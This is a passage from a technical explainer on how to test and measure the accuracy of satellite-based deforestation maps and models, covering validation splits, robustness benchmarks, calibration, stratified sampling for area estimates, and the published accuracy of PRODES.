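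Field data then cast doubt on the recall figures. In *Harvested area did not increase abruptly* (2022), Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues compared the map with more than 120,000 observations from 44,000 forest inventory plots in Finland and Sweden, where crews had recorded logging. The share of harvested plots that the map detected jumped after 2015. The crews recorded a fairly stable area of final felling, while the area of thinning that appeared on the map grew considerably.

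They calculated that the original increases of 54% for Finland and 36% for Sweden were overestimated by 188% and 851%. If those percentages are relative to the corrected increases, the corrected figures are about 19% and 4%. Finland's 54% is not the same figure as the 54% in the table, probably because the first article compared individual countries with 2004–2015. The corrected areas still include thinning and false detections, so they are not estimates of the true harvest.

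The two sides disagree mainly about how much harvest the map missed before 2016. Breidenbach and colleagues object that the sample relied on Landsat to date each felling. If the older Landsat data showed some fellings late, the reference data would contain the same error as the map, so recall would look steady when it was not.

Ceccherini, Duveiller and Grassi (2022), in *Potentials and limitations of NFIs and remote sensing*, replied that validation with field plots alone also has problems. Crews revisit plots only every five years, so field data also leave the year of a felling uncertain, and the Nordic team had used the map's date wherever the map gave one. In a rejoinder, Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues said this choice could only have made the map look better.

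The field plots are the stronger evidence on recall, because crews can find stumps without relying on a satellite. The original estimate of a 49% increase is too high, as the original study's own sample suggests for the two countries that mattered most. Felling probably did increase somewhat, but the field data are consistent with at most a modest increase in Finland and a very small one in Sweden. Nobody has checked all 26 countries in the same detail, so the figure for Europe remains unsettled.

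### What the makers of the Maryland map advise

Part of the dispute was about whether users had been warned against using the data for trends. Palahí and colleagues wrote that the Global Forest Watch website advised against it. Ceccherini and colleagues replied that the documentation mentioned a change of algorithm only in 2011, and that other published studies had used the series in the same way.

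The University of Maryland warned in 2015, in a passage that Breidenbach and colleagues quote, that Landsat 8 might limit the consistency of the series and that a full validation was still to come. Its notes on an earlier update list new training data and better image filtering among the changes. *A Fresh Look at Forests, 2011-2013* (Potapov, Hansen and colleagues, 2015) reported that some extra loss appeared simply because new images had reached the archive. But none of these warnings identified 2015 as the year of a major break.

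Global Forest Watch's *Assessing Trends in Tree Cover Loss Over 20 Years of Data* says that detection improved particularly from 2015 onwards. *Annual Tree Cover Loss Data Explained*, from the World Resources Institute, which runs the Global Forest Watch website, describes three successive algorithms. The first processed 2001–2012 as one block, the second looked for changes within four-year windows for 2013 and 2014, and the third detected change year by year from 2015. In *Data and Methods*, the institute advises caution when comparing older and newer years.

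Global Forest Watch repeats that advice for the latest version, which runs to 2025, because the university has still not reprocessed the whole series with the newer method. The newer method is better at detecting some kinds of loss, including those from smallholders' rotating plots in the tropics, selective logging and short-cycle plantations. A country where these are common can therefore show rising tree cover loss after 2015 even if people cut no more than before. Palahí and colleagues recommend using the map to choose sample points and estimating the area from those points, with both kinds of error included, instead of adding up the map's pixels.

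## Testing a model's robustness before it is used

Engineers usually estimate a model's accuracy by training it on some of their labelled data and testing it on the rest. The score predicts accuracy in use well only if the test data differ from the training data about as much as the data the model will later be used on, which can come from different forests, years and satellites. The traditional method of choosing test pixels or image tiles at random makes that difference far too small.

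### Why a random split flatters a model

If an engineer assigns a random 80% of all pixels to training, about 720 of the 900 Sentinel-2 pixels in a nine-hectare clearing go into the training set and 180 into the test set. The chance that a test pixel has none of its eight neighbours in the training set is

$$0.2^8 \approx 0.0000026$$

or about one in 400,000. The neighbours usually show the same bare soil on the same day, and an interpreter labelled them all with one outline. A network that has only memorised how this clearing looks will still score well on the other 180 pixels. Assigning whole tiles at random doesn't fully solve the problem, because adjacent tiles often come from the same image and contain parts of the same clearing.

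Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured the effect for forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare, in central Africa. They had field measurements of 11.8 million trees, averaged over about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict each square's biomass from satellite, climate and terrain data, then tested the model in two ways. R² is the share of the variation in biomass that the model explains.

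| Test | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out squares at random | 0.53 | 56.5 tonnes per hectare |
| Hold out whole clusters of squares, up to 150 km across | 0.14 | 77.5 tonnes per hectare |
| For comparison, guess the average everywhere | – | 82 tonnes per hectare |

A further test excluded all training squares within a set distance of each test square. R² was about 0.50 with no gap, 0.15 with a gap of 50 km, and almost zero beyond 100 km. A model given only the coordinates of each square did about as well as the one given satellite and climate data. Those data were also enough to predict a square's location to within about 25 km, so the model was probably using them to infer where a square was and then basing its estimate on the biomass of nearby training squares.

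The gap can be much smaller. *A Dual-Track Curation-and-Classification Framework for Resolving Ground-Truth Label Noise* (2026), a study of wheat mapping in Punjab, reports an accuracy of 78.8% with a random split and 75.4% when the test fields came from separate areas. *Fields of The World* (2024), which presents a dataset of farm field boundaries, reports no significant difference in results between test patches that bordered training patches and those that did not. But the patches that did not were in the middle of blocks only three patches wide, so training data were still close by. The comparison could therefore detect leakage between adjacent patches, but not the effect of similarity across a whole district.

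A model has less need for cues specific to one place when the sensor clearly records its target. Field edges are visible in an image, whereas differences in biomass barely change the image of a dense forest. Fresh clearing is probably more like field edges than biomass, but the three-site Brazilian experiment shows that a model may not work in another forest even when its target is visible.

### When a spatial split is too strict

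Holding out whole regions can make a model look worse than it is, as Wadoux and colleagues argued in a 2021 paper, *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. If the labels are spread evenly over the area to be mapped, every new pixel has a training point nearby. A test that removes all labels within 200 km is then harder than the task the model will face. Wadoux and colleagues prefer a fresh random sample of the mapped area, checked independently of the model.

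In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) agree that such a sample is best but look for a substitute when nobody can collect one. They repeated and extended Wadoux's simulation, which maps biomass in part of the Amazon basin using invented values that are known everywhere. Random splits gave accurate estimates when the training points were spread at random, but overly optimistic ones when the points were clustered. Splitting the data into spatial blocks usually gave overly pessimistic estimates.

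One solution is to test the model at about the same distances from training data as the places it will map. The analyst measures how far each place on the future map lies from its nearest training point, then splits the labels so that the test points lie about as far from the remaining training points. For example, if most of the land to be mapped is 20 to 60 km from a labelled tile, the test tiles should also be 20 to 60 km from the training tiles. A random split might put them 2 km away, and a split by state 400 km away. In simulations, the matched split gave reliable estimates in every case except one, in which the model had to map an entirely new region. In that case, even the matched and block splits gave estimates that were too optimistic.

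By this reasoning, both of Ploton and colleagues' R² values can be correct, the higher one close to the field plots and the lower one in the large gaps between them. For deforestation, the right way to split the data for testing depends on who will use the model. INPE has labels from all over the Amazon, so to map next year's clearing there, it mainly needs to test the model on an unseen year. A government in the Congo Basin that borrows the model needs to test it on an unseen region.

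*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports both kinds of score and treats them as upper and lower bounds. That is reasonable within one valley, but Linnenbrink and colleagues' simulation of a new region suggests that a model used on a new continent can score below the lower bound.

### Holding out regions, years and sensors

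A full test changes one condition at a time, then several together. Suppose an agency has labels from five states and wants to use its model in others. It could train and test the model as follows.

| What changes | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Four states, 2017–2021 | Fifth state, 2017–2021 |
| Year | Five states, 2017–2021 | Same states, drought of 2023–2024 |
| Region and year | Four states, 2017–2021 | Fifth state, 2023–2024 |
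| Sensor | Landsat images | Sentinel-2 images of the same places and dates |

The agency should repeat the regional test five times, holding out each state once, because a single state may be unusually easy or hard. Some states may also contain too little clearing to test on. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) warns that a spatial split can reduce the variety of labels in the test set. If a held-out reserve contains only five clearings, missing one lowers recall by 20 percentage points.

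For the test on years, the training and test pairs must not share an image. If a model is trained on the pair from 2021 and 2022 and tested on the pair from 2022 and 2023, one of the two images in each test pair was also used in training. The test years should also include the conditions that the agency is worried about. A score from another wet year would be a poor guide to how many leafless forests the model will mark as deforested in a drought. The test should also cover all seasons if the agency will issue alerts all year.

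*Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models Against a Supervised Baseline* (2025), a study of habitat change in the Alps, combines several of these precautions. The researchers divided the study area into 1.5-kilometre cells and assigned whole cells to training, validation or testing. They also tested on images from 2019 and 2020, after removing training and validation data within 128 metres of those test patches. This buffer prevents overlap, but it is far shorter than the 120 km over which biomass in central Africa remained similar, so the later images still show terrain similar to that in the training data.

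To test a model on a new sensor, the agency needs images from the old and new satellites taken close together in time. Otherwise a drop in accuracy could come from a change in the forest. The agency should also keep the final test set out of every decision about the model. If engineers try thirty settings and keep the one that scores best on the held-out state, that score is no longer independent.

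The test labels should come from a different source than the training labels. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) reports that models partly reproduce the errors in their training labels. If interpreters routinely miss clearings on shaded slopes, a network trained on their maps may learn to miss them too. A test against the same interpreters' maps would count those omissions as correct.

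### Degrading the images

Tests across regions and years show how much accuracy falls but seldom reveal why, because several conditions change at once. Engineers can isolate one cause by damaging a copy of a correctly labelled image. The cleared land is the same in both images, so any change in the model's map comes from the damage.

*RSPDBench* (Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models this way on five datasets. Seven were versions of foundation models, large networks that developers train on big image archives and then adapt to particular tasks. The other two were trained from scratch. Each defect had three levels, based on the published specifications of Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8.

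| Defect | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness error in all bands | ±3% | ±8% | ±15% |
| Misalignment between bands | 0.3 pixels | 1 pixel | 2 pixels |
| Ratio of signal to added noise | 100 | 33 | 20 |
| Loss of detail in a 10-metre image | Blur only | 20-metre pixels | 40-metre pixels |

The mild level is roughly what a working satellite may produce. For example, Sentinel-2's specification allows a brightness error of up to 5%, with a goal of 3%.

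The ranking of models under loss of detail was largely reversed under brightness errors in satellite images. One encoder (the part of a network that turns an image into numbers) was designed to take account of pixel size, and it coped best with the loss of detail but was the most sensitive to brightness errors. Testing defects one at a time can make a model look much safer than it is. When several defects occurred together, performance fell by up to 38 percentage points more than under the worst of them alone.

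A brightness error that multiplies every band by the same factor *p* leaves NDVI unchanged:

$$\frac{p \times NIR - p \times Red}{p \times NIR + p \times Red} = \frac{NIR - Red}{NIR + Red}$$

A rule based on NDVI would pass this test perfectly but fail when a supplier adds 1,000 to every pixel value, as ESA did in 2022. RSPDBench does not include such an offset, so an agency should add one to its own tests. The agency can also simulate thin haze by adding 0.03 to red reflectance and 0.01 to near infrared, a missing band by replacing its values with the training average, and the gaps in Landsat 7 images by adding blank stripes.

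Cloud needs a separate rule because it can hide whether forest has been cleared. The correct output for a clearing under thick cloud is "no data". The agency should score such pixels separately and count a report of standing forest as an error.

Models that compare images from two dates need an extra test in which only the later image is degraded. Haze in one image can look like a change on the ground, whereas haze in both may partly cancel out. Alignment tests should also shift only one image, because shifting both by two 10-metre pixels just moves the whole map by 20 metres.

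### Reporting the worst group

An average score can hide a model's failure in one region or on one kind of image defect. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) shows this by testing models on six tasks with twelve kinds of image damage, each at five levels. The table gives the accuracy of five foundation models on one of those tasks, classifying aerial scenes by type.

| Model | Undamaged images | Average over twelve defects | Worst defect |
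|---|---|---|---|
| SATLAS | 90.9% | 74.1% | 32.4% (motion blur) |
| SatMAE | 72.1% | 59.9% | 28.3% (haze) |
| SatMAE++ | 91.4% | 67.5% | 29.4% (motion blur) |
| RemoteCLIP, large version | 95.5% | 90.3% | 74.5% (motion blur) |
| GeoRSCLIP, large version | 97.4% | 91.8% | 71.0% (motion blur) |

GeoRSCLIP has the best average score, but its worst score is lower than RemoteCLIP's. SATLAS beats SatMAE by 14 points on average, but SatMAE scores 63.9% under motion blur, almost twice SATLAS's score. An agency would need to know which defects its images are likely to have before choosing a model.

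For deforestation, the groups should include regions, forest types, years, sensors and clearing sizes. An average weighted by area is especially misleading because a few large ranches can outweigh thousands of small plots. If small plots make up a tenth of the cleared area, a model that finds 95% of the clearing on large ranches but only 40% on small plots still has an overall recall of 89.5%. The agency should also report precision for each group, since a model can miss few clearings in a group and still make many false detections there.

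The lowest score among many small groups depends partly on chance. If true recall is 80% in each of ten regions, and each region has 20 test clearings, the lowest regional score will typically be about 65% by chance alone. The agency should therefore publish the number of clearings in each group and a margin of error for each score, and collect more test data where the score is poor.

### Checking stated probabilities

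Many models attach a probability to each alert, and an official may treat 90% as strong evidence. A model is calibrated if about 90 of every 100 such alerts turn out to be real. Analysts test this by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence, then comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|accuracy_b - confidence_b|$$

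Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *N* is the total.

This average can conceal exactly the mistakes that matter to a landholder. Imagine a map of 10,000 pixels on which a model marks 100 as cleared with 90% confidence, and only 60 of them really are. If its confidence about the other 9,900 pixels is accurate, the ECE is

$$\frac{100}{10{,}000} \times |0.60 - 0.90| = 0.003$$

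which looks excellent. Among the marked pixels alone, the error is 0.30. An agency should calculate it for the marked land separately. It should also report precision and recall, because a model can be perfectly calibrated and useless. If 1% of the land is cleared, a model that assigns every pixel a 1% probability has no calibration error and finds nothing.

Calibration can also fail when a model is used in a new area. In the earlier example of a new road and a reserve, a stated probability of 90% that was accurate along the road would be far too high in the reserve, where only 7% of the marks were correct.

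In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested how 16 encoders handle degraded images. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each encoder and applied simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels. In the four scene-classification datasets, average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under the third level of cloud. Confidence did not fall nearly as fast, so almost all the models became overconfident. The expected calibration error was about 0.04 on clean images but passed 0.2 for 15 of the 16 encoders at that level of cloud.

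Lehmann and colleagues found that a model's calibration rank on clean images barely predicted its rank under cloud. The correlation between the two rankings, on a measure where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones, was 0.07 at the third level. For accuracy rankings, it was 0.39.

Temperature scaling, the usual fix, divides the model's raw scores by a single number chosen on clean data, but it could not make up for the damage from cloud. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Holding back the least confident predictions for human review did not solve the problem either, because many wrong predictions had high confidence. An agency that sends only its doubtful alerts to an interpreter could miss these errors. The exact figures will not apply to deforestation alerts, because the clouds were artificial and the tasks did not include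 deforestation, but an agency can easily repeat the test on its own alerts.

### The area of applicability

Even a careful test covers only the conditions for which the agency has labels. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) proposed mapping a model's area of applicability, where its test score can reasonably be expected to hold. Their method calculates the map from the model's inputs, without labels from the new area.

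The analyst first divides each input by its standard deviation in the training data, so that metres and reflectances become comparable. Each input is then multiplied by its importance to the model. The distance between pixels *a* and *b* is

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \left(\frac{a_j - b_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

where *σ<sub>j</sub>* is the standard deviation of input *j* and *w<sub>j</sub>* is its importance. The dissimilarity index of a new pixel is its distance to the nearest training point, divided by the average distance between training points.

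Suppose a model uses NDVI (standard deviation 0.10, importance 2) and elevation (standard deviation 200 metres, importance 0.5). A pixel in hill forest differs from its nearest training point by 0.05 in NDVI and 400 metres in elevation. After scaling and weighting, each difference equals 1, so the distance is √2, or 1.41. If training points are 2.0 apart on average, the index is 0.71.

To decide whether 0.71 is too high, the analyst calculates the same index for every training point, using only neighbours from a different part of the split used in testing. Meyer and Pebesma set the limit at the 95th percentile of these values, which they chose by comparing several limits in 972 simulations. The later published version, as described in *waywiser* (2023), instead sets it at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, a common rule for outliers. With a limit of 0.6, the hill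 forest would fall outside the area of applicability.

In one simulated map of Europe, the model's typical error was 0.08 in testing. Across the map, it was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside. Disagreement among the model's decision trees, a more common measure of uncertainty, did not match the pattern of real errors. All the trees were trained on the same data, so they could give the same wrong answer in an environment missing from that data.

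The index has several blind spots:

- **The wrong label for familiar pixels.** A harvested eucalyptus stand can look just like cleared natural forest, so its index will be low even if the model wrongly calls it deforestation.
- **Resemblance to the wrong class.** The index measures the distance to any training point. Leafless forest in a drought may lie close to training pixels of cleared land, which puts it inside the area of applicability and makes a false detection likely.
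- **A change in how common clearing is.** The reserve in the earlier example contains forest that looks the same as along the road, so the index would not warn of the fall in precision.
- **A single odd training point.** One unusual example can bring a whole region inside the limit. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes a remedy, which is to count how many training points lie within the limit.

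A high index means that nobody has tested the model on anything similar, but it does not prove that the model is wrong. Meyer and Pebesma simulated cases in which the inputs almost fully determined the answer. They expect the index to track real error less closely where the inputs predict poorly.

The method is harder to apply to neural networks because raw pixels have no fixed importance. Engineers can instead measure distances between the network's internal representations, but these distances may not reflect a change in the images. Lehmann and colleagues found that cloud, noise and blur shifted the representations less in encoders trained on satellite images than in those trained on ordinary photographs, even though the satellite encoders lost just as much useful information. A distance test that uses their representations could therefore accept images that the model can no longer interpret.

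### Tests across regions

Two benchmarks test models on regions that were missing from their training data. *A Benchmark for Geographic Distribution Shift in Smallholder Agroforestry* tests how well models find individual trees in high-resolution satellite images of Indian farms. The farms are in several agro-ecological zones, each an area of similar climate and soils. Networks did well in the conventional test but much worse in zones left out of training. Two foundation models, SAM and Grounding DINO, improved the results somewhat, but their accuracy also fell in new zones. Both were developed for general computer vision, so their results do not show how much pretraining on satellite images would help.

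Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, built a larger dataset, DSGR, to test image classification across world regions. Labelled images from Africa and Oceania are scarce, so models used there often have to be trained elsewhere. The researchers trained models on one or more regions and tested them on others. They compared domain generalisation techniques, which aim to make a model work in regions missing from its training data.

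The specialised techniques performed about equally poorly. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, did better than recent specialised methods when the researchers combined it with CLIP, a foundation model trained on pictures and their captions. The choice of starting model therefore mattered more than the specialised training methods, at least for classifying whole images.

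### What foundation models add

Pretraining on satellite images helps most when a task uses bands beyond visible colour. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared 100 models on 20 datasets under the same settings. General vision models were competitive at classifying colour images and mapping high-resolution ones. Models pretrained on satellite images did better on multispectral images, which include the infrared bands that help reveal clearing.

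*Beyond Accuracy* compared 16 encoders and found no advantage, on average, from pretraining on satellite images instead of general ones. On clean images, satellite encoders scored 84.7% and general encoders 83.9%, though two of the four datasets had only colour images, which could hide a benefit from other spectral bands. Both kinds of pretraining clearly helped, since a baseline with random, untrained filters scored 73.9%. Satellite pretraining did not make the encoders more stable under cloud, noise or blur, and it made overconfidence worse.

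Foundation models may also help where labels are scarce. *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026), a review, cites a global benchmark in which pretraining on several kinds of data helped when there were few labels, although accuracy in new regions remained a problem. According to the review, foundation models do not consistently beat networks trained from scratch for one task. A pretrained model is therefore worth trying in a country with a few hundred labelled clearings, though a country with decades of PRODES-style maps has less to gain from one.

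The best kind of pretraining depends on the task. In REOBench, models trained on pairs of images and text lost the least accuracy when classifying scenes in degraded images. Models trained to fill in hidden parts of images did better at detailed land-cover mapping, which is closer to mapping clearings. One of these, ScaleMAE, averaged 60.0% overlap between mapped and true areas on degraded images, compared with 46.3% for the smaller version of GeoRSCLIP, an image-text model. ScaleMAE's score dropped more because of the degradation, by 8.9 points against 5.2, so choosing the model with the smaller drop would have meant choosing the worse map.

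Published rankings are a poor guide to choosing among the leading models. In the *geo-eval-harness* comparison, the 95% confidence intervals of any two of the ten best classifiers overlapped 73% of the time on a single dataset. A small lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, although overlap does not prove that two models are equally good. Using more computation was only weakly related to better maps. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), an audit of 152 papers, found that differences in test settings often make published scores impossible to compare. In 46 cases, papers reported scores more than ten percentage points apart for the same model on the same benchmark.

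These studies don't establish which model would best detect deforestation. Li and colleagues left out change detection, radar and multispectral images, while DSGR and the Indian benchmark cover other tasks. Komathy and Amali note that few studies compare deforestation models across ecosystems and periods. An agency considering a foundation model would have to compare it itself with a network trained from scratch on local labels and a simple NDVI rule, testing all three on the same unseen regions and drought years.

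## Measuring the errors of a published deforestation map

Tests made before a model is used predict its performance. After an agency publishes a map, analysts can measure the map's actual accuracy by checking a random sample of places against better evidence. Agencies often report the result as overall accuracy, which is almost always high because clearing is rare.

### Overall accuracy when clearing is rare

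Suppose people clear 3,000 hectares of a million-hectare forest in a year. A map with a recall of 90% correctly marks 2,700 of those hectares as cleared. It also wrongly marks 0.2% of the standing forest, or 1,994 hectares, as cleared. The table compares this case with a drought year in which the wrongly marked share doubles, a year with half as much clearing, and a map that marks nothing.

| | Normal year | Drought | Half the clearing | Blank map |
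|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really cleared (ha) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Correctly marked (ha) | 2,700 | 2,700 | 1,350 | 0 |
| Wrongly marked (ha) | 1,994 | 3,988 | 1,997 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Precision | 58% | 40% | 40% | – |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |

In the drought, the map's precision falls from 58% to 40%, so most of the land it marks as deforested is still standing forest. Its overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, but that makes it slightly less accurate than a blank map that marks no deforestation.

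Precision falls just as far when clearing halves, for the same reason it was lower in the reserve than along the new road in the earlier example. If clearing fell to 300 hectares, precision would be 12%. As a government reduces deforestation, a growing share of the map's detections will therefore be false unless its mapmakers also improve the map.

The same errors distort the yearly total. In the normal year, the map marks 4,694 hectares as deforested, 56% more than people cleared. In the drought, the marked area grows by 42% even though clearing does not increase. When clearing halves, the marked area shrinks by only 29%.

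### Estimating the cleared area from a sample

A simple random sample is inefficient because clearing is so rare. Of 600 points scattered over the million hectares, about three would fall on marked land and about two on land that was actually cleared. Analysts instead split the map into parts, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. The simplest design has one stratum for marked land and one for unmarked forest. An interpreter then labels each point from better images or a field visit, preferably without knowing what the map shows there.

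Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*, set out the procedure that most mapmakers now cite. Their advice is the same as Palahí and colleagues later gave for the Maryland map, which is to estimate the cleared area from the sample. With two strata, the estimate is

$$\hat{A} = A_m\,\frac{c_m}{n_m} + A_u\,\frac{c_u}{n_u}$$

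Here *A<sub>m</sub>* and *A<sub>u</sub>* are the marked and unmarked areas, *n* is the number of points checked in each, and *c* is how many of those points were cleared. The first term removes false detections from the marked area, and the second adds clearing that the map missed.

Suppose an analyst checks 300 points in each stratum of the normal year's map. On marked land, 173 points prove to be cleared, a precision of 58%. In unmarked forest, none do. The estimate is then

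$$4{,}694 \times \frac{173}{300} + 995{,}306 \times \frac{0}{300} \approx 2{,}700\ hectares$$

which is much closer to the true 3,000 than the map's own total of 4,694.

Each point has to be weighted by the area it represents, as in the formula. The unweighted accuracy is 79% (473 of the 600 points are correct), while the weighted accuracy is 99.8%. Unweighted accuracy depends on how the analyst divided the points between the strata, so it cannot be compared with a figure from another map.

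Precision and recall usually appear under other names in accuracy reports. MapBiomas, a Brazilian network that maps land cover, calls precision "user's accuracy" and recall "producer's accuracy".

### Why missed clearing is hard to estimate

Precision is fairly cheap to measure. With 300 points on marked land, the 95% margin of error in this example is about 6 percentage points, or 260 hectares. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed clearing is scattered through a very large area. Each of the 300 points in unmarked forest stands for

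$$\frac{995{,}306}{300} \approx 3{,}300\ hectares$$

Only 300 hectares of the unmarked forest were cleared, so there is a 91% chance that none of the points will land on them. The analyst would then estimate a recall of 100%. If one point does land on them, the estimated missed clearing rises to 3,300 hectares and the estimated recall drops to 45%. The true recall is 90%, but this sample can only produce estimates of 100%, or of 45% or less.

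The margin of error shows the problem only if the analyst finds at least one missed point. The standard error of the area estimate is

$$SE = \sqrt{A_m^2\,\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m-1} + A_u^2\,\frac{p_u(1-p_u)}{n_u-1}}$$

where *p* is the share of each stratum's points that were cleared. With one missed point, the estimate is about 6,000 hectares, give or take 6,500. With none, *p<sub>u</sub>* is zero and the second term vanishes, so the formula gives a margin of only 260 hectares. That is far too confident. A common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit for an event that never appeared in *n* trials at 3/*n*. Here that is 1% of the unmarked forest, or nearly 10,000 hectares, more than three times the real clearing.

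Simply adding points is expensive. The analyst would need about 33,000 of them in unmarked forest to expect ten missed clearings.

Moving sample points between the strata improves the estimate of either precision or area but worsens the other. *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (2012) notes that analysts often put extra points in mapped change, which gives a better estimate of precision but not necessarily of area. If the analyst moved 200 of the 300 forest points to marked land, the margin of error for precision would shrink from about 6 percentage points to 4, but each remaining forest point would represent almost 10,000 hectares, making the area estimate less certain.

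A better option is a separate stratum for forest near mapped clearings. Missed clearing tends to lie close to mapped clearing, because people often extend existing fields and roads and mapmakers often draw the edges of a clearing too tightly. Suppose that a strip of 50,000 hectares around the marked land contains 240 of the 300 missed hectares. The analyst adds 300 points there and keeps 300 in the remaining forest. Each missed point in the strip then represents 167 hectares. The sample will typically contain one or two such points, giving an estimated recall of 94% or 89%. If the extra 300 points were spread over all the unmarked forest instead, each missed point would represent about 1,660 hectares.

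The strip does not help with clearing far from any road. One missed point in the remaining 945,000 hectares would add about 3,150 hectares to the estimate, and finding none there would not rule out a new mine or a remote ranch. An agency concerned about such clearing needs other evidence, such as data from a second satellite system, to decide where to add points.

Mistakes in the reference data also affect recall more than precision. If interpreters wrongly label 0.5% of standing forest as cleared, their estimate of missed clearing will include about 5,000 hectares that were never cleared. Olofsson and colleagues therefore advise analysts to check how much the reference labels vary and how often they may be wrong. One way is to have several people label each point separately.

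### The published accuracy of PRODES

According to *A confiabilidade do PRODES*, INPE ran PRODES for almost thirty years before anyone estimated the map's accuracy. The paper made a first estimate for the state of Mato Grosso in 2014. It used two strata, the year's deforestation and the remaining forest, and three evaluators labelled the points independently.

Later tests cover most of the country. In March 2026, INPE collected the results in a short note responding to claims that PRODES makes many errors.

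| Map | Tested by | Sample | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon forest, 2022 | Federal University of Goiás | 1,495 points | 98.8% (± 0.4) |
| Amazon non-forest vegetation | Federal University of Goiás | Not given in the note | 96% (± 0.6) |
| Cerrado, 2022 | Federal University of Goiás | 697 points in natural vegetation | 94.3% |
| Atlantic Forest, 2023 | National Institute of the Atlantic Forest | 2,084 points | 99%, or 88% with older clearing |

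The Amazon test is well designed. A university drew the points at random from recently cleared land, forest near clearings and isolated forest. Its interpreters could look at several images a year from 2019 to 2022, which made it easier to tell a clearing from a leafless canopy or a patch of haze. However, their software shows Landsat images, and INPE's own interpreters also mapped 2022 mainly from Landsat, so both groups may have missed the same small or faint clearings.

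The note gives neither precision nor recall for new clearing in any of these maps, and it refers readers to a separate 2023 report for the Amazon and Cerrado results. Overall accuracy cannot replace precision and recall, because very different errors can produce the same 98.8%. If that figure is an unweighted share, about 18 of the 1,495 points were wrong. Suppose each stratum had about 500 points. If all 18 errors were on marked land, precision would be about 96% and the test would have found no missed clearing. If all 18 were in isolated forest, the map would have missed clearing on 3.6% of that forest. PRODES mapped about 0.4% of the remaining Amazon forest as newly cleared in 2022, so in the second case the map would have missed far more clearing than it found.

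The 98.8% figure is just as hard to interpret if the university weighted it by area, as Olofsson and colleagues recommend. With 0.4% of the forest newly cleared, a blank map, which shows no clearing, would be 99.6% accurate. The test covered only the 108 satellite scenes that INPE treats as priorities, where clearing is more common, but even at 1% a blank map would score 99.0%. PRODES is obviously more useful than a blank map. INPE audits every polygon, so the map's precision is probably high, but the 98.8% figure is not evidence of that.

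In the Cerrado, INPE reports 17 errors among the 697 points in areas of natural vegetation, an error rate of 2.4%. The overall error rate was 5.7%, so the map must have done worse on the rest of the sample, which presumably includes the land that a bank or an inspector would ask about. INPE does not say whether the 17 errors were missed clearings or false detections. If the map showed natural vegetation at these points and the interpreters found cleared land, the errors were missed clearings. About 966,000 square kilometres of the Cerrado still had natural vegetation in 2023, based on the cleared total published by Almeida and colleagues. If the points represent that area evenly, the missed clearings would cover about 23,600 square kilometres, nearly three times what INPE mapped as cleared in 2024, though some or all of this could be clearing from earlier years. If instead the map showed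 clearing where the interpreters saw natural vegetation, the errors were false detections, and the estimate of missed clearing would have to come from other points.

In the Atlantic Forest, the map separated natural vegetation from recent deforestation with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 88% when the test included classes of older deforestation. INPE attributes the drop to the difficulty of interpreting such land in satellite images. People have cleared about 71% of this biome, so the older classes cover most of it. The lower score is the relevant one for a buyer checking whether a field dates from before or after a cut-off year. INPE concludes that accuracy was above 94% in every case, but the 88% score is an exception.

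Testing is also uneven across biomes. For the Pampa, INPE says that Ibama, the federal environmental enforcement agency, validated the data, but it gives no figure. Ibama also uses PRODES in its inspections, so it is a less independent judge than a university. The note mentions only a field trip for the Pantanal and no test for the Caatinga. In the Amazon, clouds hid about 2.7% of the forest in 2022, and testing the published map reveals little about clearing in places that no interpreter could see.

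The small number of polygons that landholders have asked INPE to review, which INPE also cites, is weak evidence of the map's accuracy. People rarely contest an error they have not noticed, and landholders have no reason to report missed clearing on their own farms.

The 2022 results may not hold for newer maps, which interpreters make mainly from Sentinel-2 images. INPE (2024) announced a separate technical note on that change. INPE also estimated about half as much clearing for 2025 as for 2022. If precision was 95% in 2022 and interpreters still mislabel the same area of standing forest as cleared, precision would now be about 90%. Better images could offset that loss, but checking this would require a new sample.

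### Error rates of alert systems

Alerts are harder to test than yearly maps because their errors depend on when the analyst counts them. Suppose a system finds 40 of 100 clearings within fifteen days, 70 within two months and 90 by the end of the year. Its recall is 40%, 70% or 90% depending on the cutoff, but only the first figure is useful to an inspector who wants to stop a clearing in progress.

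Precision depends on which alerts the analyst includes. For example, a system might issue 1,000 first alerts. Later images confirm 700, of which 680 are real, and the system drops the other 300, of which 30 are real. The confirmed alerts have a precision of 97%. For an inspector who sets out as soon as an alert appears, the precision is 71%, because 710 of the 1,000 first alerts are real.

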